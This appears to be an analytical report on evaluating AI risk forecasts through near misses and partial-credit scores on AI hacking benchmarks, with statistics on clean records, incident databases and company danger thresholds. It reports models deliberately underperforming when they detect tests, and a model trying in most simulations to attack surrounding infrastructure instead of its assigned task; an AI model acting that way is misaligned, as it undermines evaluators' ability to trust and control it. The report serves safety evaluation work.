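# Judging AI risk forecasts by how close failures came

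## Threat models, rare failures and measures of closeness

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, such as a crippling cyberattack or the escape of a powerful system from human control. Companies and governments use these forecasts to decide which AI systems to test, restrict or hold back, but forecasters disagree widely. People usually settle such disagreements by waiting and counting how often the predicted event happens, which works slowly here because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works have the same problem with their own disasters, so they also study accidents that almost happened. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, treat the study of these near misses as one of the important safety tools in those industries. It might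 be possible to check AI risk forecasts in the same way.

### One harm, two accounts of it

A threat model describes how AI would cause a particular serious harm, including who or what acts, through which steps, and what stands in the way. Threat modeling comes from computer security and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes the kill chain (the sequence of steps an attacker must take), the attacker's skills and resources, and the bottlenecks where help from an AI would matter most. Writers on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, use the term more broadly. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* combines a development model, which describes how powerful AI comes about, with a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. The *Threat Model Literature Review* describes several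 competing threat models of this kind.

Take an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results. The agent tries to take over a company's computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI for short, built a test of this, a simulated attack in 32 steps called The Last Ones, which starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI puts the work at around 20 hours for human experts, according to the news site The Decoder. The simulated network has no active defences, and the agent starts with a foothold inside it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

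Two forecasters might both expect few damaging attacks by AI agents this year but hold rival threat models. On the skill account, agents can't yet string together the many steps an attack takes, and the damage will start soon after they can. On the defence account, agents will gain that skill quickly but it will matter little, because real networks have alarms and staff who remove intruders. The two accounts call for different precautions.

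A failure is the harmful outcome a forecast is about. The forecasters have to define it in advance, or they will argue afterwards over whether it happened. Here, the failure could be that an AI agent takes full control of a real company's network without human direction and the company loses data or money. An agent that completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones has not caused a failure, since nobody lost anything. A near miss is an event that could have become a failure but did not, such as a break-in where the agent gets deep into a real network before an engineer disconnects it. A barrier is anything that has to be overcome before the event becomes a failure, such as a password, an alarm, a skill the agent lacks, or a person who must approve a payment.

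A binary count records only whether failure occurred, or how many times. A proximity measure shows, on a graded scale, how close an event or a test came to failure.

Sources differ on what a near miss is and whether it counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and distinguish them from hazards, the conditions that make an incident possible. On a company network, an unpatched server is a hazard, and a break-in that the staff cut short is a near miss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, also includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm. Older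 fields also lack a settled definition of a near miss. *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) reports interviews with people from healthcare and other high-reliability industries, which found no clear agreement on the term. A forecast that mentions near misses therefore has to define them as carefully as it defines failure.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers run an agent 100 times against a realistic copy of a company network, count a full takeover as a failure, and never see one. The natural estimate of the failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero, but this estimate is unreliable because failures may be too rare to appear in 100 runs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

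If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is only 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean trials are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which would mean about thirty takeovers in a thousand attempts on real networks.

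Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact version. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many clean trials: 29 to get below 10%, 299 to get below 1%, and 2,995 to get below 0.1%.

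To judge which of two threat models the record supports, a forecaster needs the likelihood ratio as well as a bound on the rate. The ratio is how many times more probable the observed data are under one model than under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the ratio for 520 trials with no harm, comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. The probability of a clean record is about 0.59 under the higher rate and 0.77 under the lower, so the ratio is also about 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would then give the higher rate a 44% chance. By Kaur's formula, a tenfold shift in the odds would take about 4,600 clean trials, or about 460,000 if both rates were a hundred times smaller.

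A single actual failure would do little to distinguish these two hypotheses either. One harmful result in the 520 trials would give a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate. When one rate is double the other, one failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate, however rare failures are.

Counting failures works better when they are common, so Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests. If the failure rate is 1% on one account and 0.5% on the other, 458 trials without a failure are enough to shift the odds between them tenfold. Counting also works when the rival accounts are far apart. If the chance of a takeover were 10% per attempt on the skill account and one in ten thousand on the defence account, a hundred trials without a takeover would nearly settle the dispute. Counting works poorly when failure is rare on both accounts, as it often is in disputes over catastrophic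 harm.

All these figures assume that trials are independent, and applying them to the real world also assumes that test conditions resemble real use. A hundred runs by one agent on one test network fit these assumptions poorly. If some quirk of the network blocks the agent once, it will probably block it every time, so the hundred runs provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent runs. Kaur adds that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. So 3/n is closer to a best case than to a cautious estimate.

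### What public incident counts mix together

Incidents outside the laboratory are also harder to interpret because nobody knows the number of trials. The number of incidents in a public database is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and what share of the harm is reported. Suppose recorded break-ins by AI agents rise from ten to forty in a year. Agents may have become four times as dangerous, or each agent could be as dangerous as before while twice as many are in use and journalists report twice the share of break-ins. Reporting delays add to the uncertainty, since a recent month with few recorded incidents may have had more that haven't been reported yet.

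Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that databases built on news reports favour acute, dramatic events reported in English, and that one entry can represent a single harm or hundreds. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one harm each, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, so nearly all the harms came from the other six, which were three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts built on material such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold and harms at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous each conversation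 became.

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where a public database of AI incidents can be checked against better records. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database gained zero to four driverless-car incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Reports reached the database 170 days late on average, but shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation, so delay cannot be the main explanation for the mismatch.

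Abraham and colleagues then tested whether the database could at least support a coarser inference. They borrowed six phases from epidemic surveillance, such as "Rapid Expansion" and "Endemic and Mitigated", and applied the same rules to each source to assign every month a phase. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

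Two features of the database lower kappa. It held no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that the state's reports never produced, so the two sources could not have agreed then, whatever the trend. It also includes a few incidents from outside California and some in which a human was supervising a Tesla. But the empty months are themselves a large part of the problem, and the weak correlation between the raw counts does not depend on the phases.

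The mileage figures show why a denominator is useful. From the end of 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles driven fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the counts reflected more driving, not greater danger. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so it illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. They also found that someone who knew the industry could identify the arrival of Waymo and Cruise, and Cruise's later withdrawal, from the same entries in which the statistical analysis had found no clear pattern, although a reader in 2026 already knows that these events happened.

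Official counts may not fill the gap. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law covering a handful of leading AI developers, mostly make an event reportable only if it causes harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is reportable only if death, injury or property damage follows. If an engineer disconnects an agent at the last moment, the event may therefore never be officially recorded, and the near misses that do become known are not representative of the rest.

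### Five ways to measure closeness

Tests avoid many of these problems because testers know how many trials there were and can watch each one from start to finish. But most testers keep little of what they see. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was the proportion of passes and fails. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the dividing lines.

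Testers and investigators who want to keep more information can choose among five kinds of proximity measure. The examples below all come from an imagined attack by an AI agent on a company network.

| Proximity measure | Example | Distance or ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | The agent gets through 20 of the 32 steps | Ranking |
| Numerical margin | The agent encrypts 4% of the company's files, and the forecast sets failure at 10% | Distance, in the units of the margin |
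| Probability of the bad output | Asked to attack, the model gives a 1-in-5,000 probability to a reply that complies | Distance on the model's own scale; a ranking of real risk until someone calibrates it |
| Barriers remaining | The alarm and the engineer on duty still stand between the agent and the backups | Ranking, and a rough one |
| Outside help still needed | The agent succeeds only if a person first hands it a working login | Ranking, and only among comparable kinds of help |

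The right-hand column matters because people readily do arithmetic that the scores don't justify. An agent that completes 16 of 32 steps is not necessarily halfway, because the steps differ in difficulty and the last one may be harder than the first twenty together. The score shows only that an agent at step 20 got further than an agent at step 16, and even that ranking holds only if both were tested under the same conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores The Last Ones by the share of steps completed, and reports that results on cybersecurity tests rise substantially with the amount of computation the tester allows. An agent that stopped at step 16 may have lacked the skill for step 17, or may just have run out of computation.

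A numerical margin is the difference between an observed value and the value that counts as failure. It is the only one of the five that is a distance without further argument: six percentage points of files is twice three percentage points. AISI's time horizon can be used to calculate such a margin. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a forecaster sets a threshold in hours, the margin is that threshold minus the model's time horizon. The margin is not a probability, so halving it need not double the chance of failure. The tasks can also become too easy to measure the time horizon, as happened to AISI when newer models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

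The probability of a bad output is an even more appealing measure, since it is already a probability. Language models build replies from small pieces of text and assign a probability to each possible next piece, so a tester can compute how likely a given harmful reply is even if the model never produces it during the test. Yu and colleagues warn that these probabilities mainly reflect how well a particular sequence of words fits the model, and are not calibrated estimates of the risk in use. The probability of one wording may fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 while a hundred other wordings of the same reply remain as likely as before.

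A count of the remaining barriers doesn't show how strong they are or whether they fail together. Suppose one barrier fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 2% of the time. If nobody has shown that they are independent, *R-BED* allows only an interval, from 0 to 10%. The rate is 10% when whatever defeats the stronger barrier always defeats the weaker one too, as when a single stolen administrator's password both opens the door and switches off the alarm.

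The amount of outside help an agent needs is the measure closest to how AI companies already set their limits. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members typically concern either a model that enables people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, or one that carries out an attack from end to end with no human involved. Testers can vary the help deliberately. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test that agents take both unaided and with the task broken into steps for them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that finished The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, was helped by being given access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An agent that needs only a login is closer to failure than one that needs a login and a map of the network, but this measure doesn't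 show whether it is closer than one that needs only the map.

### When closeness could help

Each of the five measures helps a forecaster only to the extent that rival hypotheses predict different results for it, so finer detail than a yes or no is not enough by itself. Kaur's analysis shows why. A test that succeeds 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% of the time under the other shifts the odds between them ninefold in a single trial, but repeating a test that succeeds 90% of the time under both never shifts the odds.

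The skill account and the defence account show both cases. On The Last Ones, where nobody is defending the network, both accounts imply that better agents will complete more steps, so a jump from 16 steps to 22 is about equally probable under both and should not change either forecaster's view. If the network had alarms and staff, the skill account would imply that better agents get further before anyone stops them, while the defence account would imply that staff keep ejecting them at about the same point. A few dozen attempts might then distinguish the two accounts even if no failure had occurred. AISI is adding active defences to its test networks to make them more realistic, which would also make the step count more useful for distinguishing the accounts.

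Even so, the forecasters would have to trust that an agent at step 30 is closer to doing harm than one at step 10, and that someone records the attempts that stopped early as well as the alarming ones. Does closeness to failure distinguish between rival threat models better than counts of failures do, and under what conditions?

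## Partial success and distance to danger thresholds in AI capability tests

Most AI safety tests record only pass or fail, but three prominent hacking tests give partial credit. Several generations of models took them during 2026, so the results show whether partial scores gave any warning before models fully succeeded.

### Three tests that give partial credit

An agent's score on The Last Ones is the number of the 32 steps it completes. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts and stops each one at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

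*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers a smaller part of an attack in finer detail. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it. Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success, although a crash alone gives an attacker little. *ExploitBench* divides the path from flaw to control into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All the flaws were already public, and each model received the official fix, which shows where the flaw is. Each model had three attempts at each flaw and got credit for every capability it achieved in any of them.

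V8 has a sandbox, a wall around the memory that holds a web page's data. Getting past it is the hardest part of the ladder. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the models reached each tier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

| Tier | What the model has managed | Eight public models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Running the flawed code | 38 to 41 | 41 |
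| 4 | Triggering the flaw, for example with a crash | 5 to 27 | 37 |
| 3 | Some control of memory inside the sandbox | 0 to 16 | 35 |
| 2 | Some control of memory outside the sandbox | 0 to 2 | 21 |
| 1 (final capability) | Running the attacker's own code | 0 | 18 |

Anthropic built the third test with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and describes it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in one version of Firefox, or 250 attempts in all. An attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of a register (one of the small stores that a processor works from) and 1 for a full exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out the browser's outer sandbox and some other defences, so an exploit that scores 1 would not be enough by itself to take over someone's computer.

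### From partial to full success

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so three times in ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI soon found that a version saved later in the model's development finished six times in ten. In July, AISI ran a joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) reports that the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps and that the two best completion rates were six and seven in ten.

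The rise on the Firefox test looks steeper. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, compares two full exploits by Opus 4.6, which had several hundred attempts, with 181 by Mythos Preview. Anthropic also counted 29 attempts in which Mythos Preview earned partial credit. The total of 210 full or partial successes is 84% of 250 attempts, which matches the rate in *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the model's system card. The summary gives Opus 4.6 a rate of 15.2%. If Opus 4.6 also had 250 attempts, about 36 of them earned partial credit, so a tester who counted only full exploits would have missed nearly all of its progress.

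| Model | Partial or full exploit | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | about 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | at least 98.0% | 98.0% |

Partial credit became less useful as the models improved. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost level in the middle column but 36 points apart in the last column.

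The full-exploit rate has a different weakness, in that a few easy flaws can inflate it. When Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview's full-exploit rate dropped from 72.4% to 4.4%, while its rate of partial or full success stayed at 85.2%. Most of the 181 full exploits therefore seem to have depended on those two flaws. For predicting how the model would do with some other flaw, the 72.4% rate was misleading, and the rate of partial or full success was more reliable.

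ExploitBench went from very hard to nearly saturated in four months. CAISI reports that in July the strongest models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so on none. In September Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 attempts, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it assembled 20 newer ones. Astra again ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

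### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an agent completes each step it attempts in The Last Ones with probability p and stops at the first step it fails. It completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so it finishes all 32 with probability p³². The average number of steps completed is the sum of pᵏ for k from 1 to 32, which equals p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps | Chance of finishing | Chance that ten attempts include no finish |
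|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% | under 0.1% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a small improvement at any one step, but it makes an agent nearly six times as likely to finish. Someone who gave each agent ten attempts and recorded only whether it finished would probably see no finishes from the first agent, about two from the second and about five from the third, and might conclude that the third had acquired some new ability. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly. The effect is stronger for longer attacks. With 100 steps, the same three agents would finish 0.003%, 0.6% and 13% of the time.

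AI researchers had argued about the same arithmetic a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored close to chance and large ones did well, with few scores in between. They called these abilities emergent. The finding worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced much of the effect. A long sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the score is roughly the accuracy per digit raised to the number of digits. When they rescored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

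Wei answered that people usually want the all-or-nothing result, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found jumps that remained even under graded scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they ranked models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality, then improved.

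Wei's answer also applies to hacking. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may come away with nothing, so a jump in completed attacks is a real jump in danger, even if skill grew slowly. The step count is useful because it can show that growth earlier, but the work by Du and colleagues is a reason not to assume a graded score always will.

### Are the 32 steps equally hard?

The published averages allow a rough check. For each model, one value of p reproduces the average number of steps, and that value predicts how often the model will finish.

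| Model | Average steps | Implied p | Predicted finishes in ten | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 0.993 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

The equal-difficulty model gets the general pattern right. No single row proves much against it, but it predicts too many finishes in every row. The Opus 4.6 result could be chance, since even if all the steps were equally hard, the model would have a 9% chance of never finishing in ten attempts. The last row assumes that the 28.5 steps and the two completion rates belong to the same models.

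Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps. If every step were equally hard, those seven should have averaged about 13. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 are 16 and 12. The agents apparently got through the early steps more reliably than equal difficulty would predict and then got stuck, which would happen if a few middle or later steps were much harder than the rest. Variation in luck or skill between attempts would not explain this, because it would produce more finishes for the same average.

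However, the token limit might explain it, since AISI found that recent models were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble keeping a long plan going.

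The name of a test can mislead people about what stopped the agent. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the test in three out of ten attempts.

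The bottleneck is much easier to see on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, the best of the public models, triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the sandbox on 13, but got outside it on only two. Opus 4.7 reached the third tier on 12 flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16, but neither got further. Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts often ended with plenty of budget left, so running out of turns was not the main cause.

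They write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but their calculation covers only the 21 flaws on which it had already got past the sandbox. The sandbox was the hardest part for Mythos Preview too. It got past the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) on which it had gained some control inside it, and then ran its own code on 18 of those 21 (86%).

Bottlenecks make a step count harder to use as a warning. An agent can complete more of the easy steps for months without getting closer to finishing, and then one new skill can get it past the hard step and put all the later ones within reach. Testers could publish the share of agents that pass each step after reaching it. An average of 16 steps could come from ten attempts that all stopped at the same place or from attempts that stopped at many different points in the network, and the two cases call for different forecasts.

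### How much warning the scores gave

Average scores on The Last Ones gave some warning. AISI judged that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 three months later. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two points in February would have expected an average of 32 steps around December. But the first finish came in April, because some attempts succeed long before the average reaches 32. The equal-difficulty model would have been more useful to the forecaster, since under it an agent that averages 16 steps has a 22% chance of finishing.

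A partial score also has to fall in the part of its range that distinguishes between models. All nine models could run the flawed code for nearly every ExploitBench flaw, so the lowest tier did not separate them, and Lee and Brumley treat it as a floor. The next tier, triggering the flaw, did separate them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Every model did so for some flaws, but the number triggered ranged from 5 to 37. Scores near the maximum can also fail to separate models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, several early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

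Models can rank differently from one tier to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the third tier on more flaws than any other public model but never got past the sandbox, while GPT-5.5 got past it twice. The ranking also depends on how the tester runs the test. When Lee and Brumley added prompts urging models to keep going, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the third tier rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini's fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical faults cut off more of its attempts.

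Human judgements of difficulty can be a poor guide as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a security company's test on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models made progress on the hard challenges without having mastered the medium ones, contrary to what a forecaster might have expected from the labels.

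AISI's time horizon uses the time a human expert needs instead of labels of this kind, but it was still a poor guide to the pace of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The two rates give very different forecasts. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. Growing from that to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt in spring 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Both forecasts were far too slow, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the error because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time.

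The 4.7-month estimate had looked reliable. Leaving out any one model moved it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR, a research organisation, had found a similar rate of 4.2 months for software tasks. These checks showed that the trend did not depend on a single past model, but not that the next model would follow it. The measurements were also weakest for long tasks, where progress mattered most, because AISI had few of them. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of all its tasks and estimated the other times. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* explains why a wide range of task lengths is useful. It fits a curve of success against task length, and it combines five sets of tasks, from commands that take under a minute to challenges that take hours, to fix the curve in place. If a model passes nearly every task, the results don't show where the curve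 falls.

AISI gave the Zero Energy test network stronger security than The Last Ones and did not plant a route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed attempt, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

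Once two models finish a test every time, testers need another graded measure to tell them apart. Time and cost still distinguished GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that successful attempts took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

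Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, had no security team watching it, and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The Last Ones also had no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy therefore weakens the part of the defence account that relies on well-built networks, but it does not test whether staff would notice and remove an intruder.

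*AgentCyberRange* (2026) addresses that question a little more directly, because some of its machines run defensive software. The models it tested in the first half of 2026 could alter their attacks to get past this software, but doing so left warning signs, and the models had trouble with long sequences of steps. Alert staff might have noticed those signs and stopped the attacks.

The tests measure what a model can do when told to attack, but some threat models depend on what it does without being told. After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, OpenAI built simulations that tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the simulations, and its successor, Astra, never did. Astra was closer than Sol to being able to cause serious harm, but it seemed less inclined to do so. OpenAI's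 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

### Distance to a company's danger threshold

AI companies use these scores to judge how close a model is to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own thresholds. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic has two tiers for hacking. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack, and a Tier 2 model runs whole operations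 alone and develops new methods.

Neither definition contains a number. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", and no score on ExploitBench or The Last Ones marks the start of Anthropic's Tier 2. Experts must therefore use test scores to judge the distance to the threshold, whereas they could calculate it if the threshold were, say, a time horizon of eight hours.

Companies need time to prepare safeguards, so it makes sense to set an alert level below the danger threshold. The gap between the two is an early-warning margin. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses early-warning tests with such an alert level so that a model does not cross the threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

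The right margin depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours and new safeguards take six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 1.7-fold in that time, so the alarm should go off at 4.8 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold, so the alarm should go off at 3.3 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than either rate, so both alarms would have come too late. A company can still gain time by slowing down. After announcing that Astra might reach Critical, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

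A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on showing that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. Under this standard, weak or inconclusive tests lead to more caution, whereas a company that acts only on proof that a model has crossed the threshold could carry on as before after the same tests.

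In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes in several ways how close Mythos 5.1 is to danger thresholds. The model is in Tier 1 for hacking but "getting closer to Tier 2". Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of replacing rare experts in chemical and biological weapons. It "does not seem close" to replacing the company's own scientists and engineers in AI research. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for manipulation, but Anthropic called that result inconclusive because models had outgrown the test and the people they were manipulating were simulated.

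Phrases like "getting closer" indicate that a model is approaching a danger threshold but give little idea of how far away it is. They would be true of a model one month from the threshold and of one five years from it. Forecasters could learn more from the current score, the score that the company would treat as crossing the threshold, and the company's estimate of the chance that the next model reaches it.

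Outsiders also can't easily compare companies. On the same day OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers. Some of the difference in ratings probably reflects a difference in capability, given Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but the companies use different definitions and ran the test under different conditions. AISI's results on Zero Energy are useful because they come from outside OpenAI. AISI concluded that they support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, and it plans to test models from other companies.

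Being close to a threshold is also different from being close to harm, because companies usually test for thresholds with safeguards switched off. Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic offers to everyone, is the same model with stricter safeguards. These pass most hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore does almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who followed only the capability scores would see both companies' models getting closer to disaster, and would miss that safeguards, one of the barriers to it, had become stronger.

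## How much evidence is lost by recording only whether failure happened

On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed showed progress that did not appear in the count of completed attacks. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence is lost by recording only that count if each threat model gives a definite probability for every possible result.

### 24 trials or 650

Suppose testers score how close an agent comes to taking over a network in each attempt, and count any score above 3 as a failure. Model A predicts normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model B predicts the same distribution, but with a mean of 0.5. Failure is rare under both models, at 0.13% of attempts under A and 0.62% under B.

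The likelihood ratio for a score x is f_B(x)/f_A(x), where f_A(x) and f_B(x) are the heights of the two curves at x. For these curves, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.5x − 0.125. A near miss with a score of 2.9 is therefore 3.8 times as probable under B as under A, while a score of −1 is about half as probable. In a binary count, both are clean trials with a ratio of 0.995, which hardly changes the odds. A failure multiplies the odds of B by 4.6.

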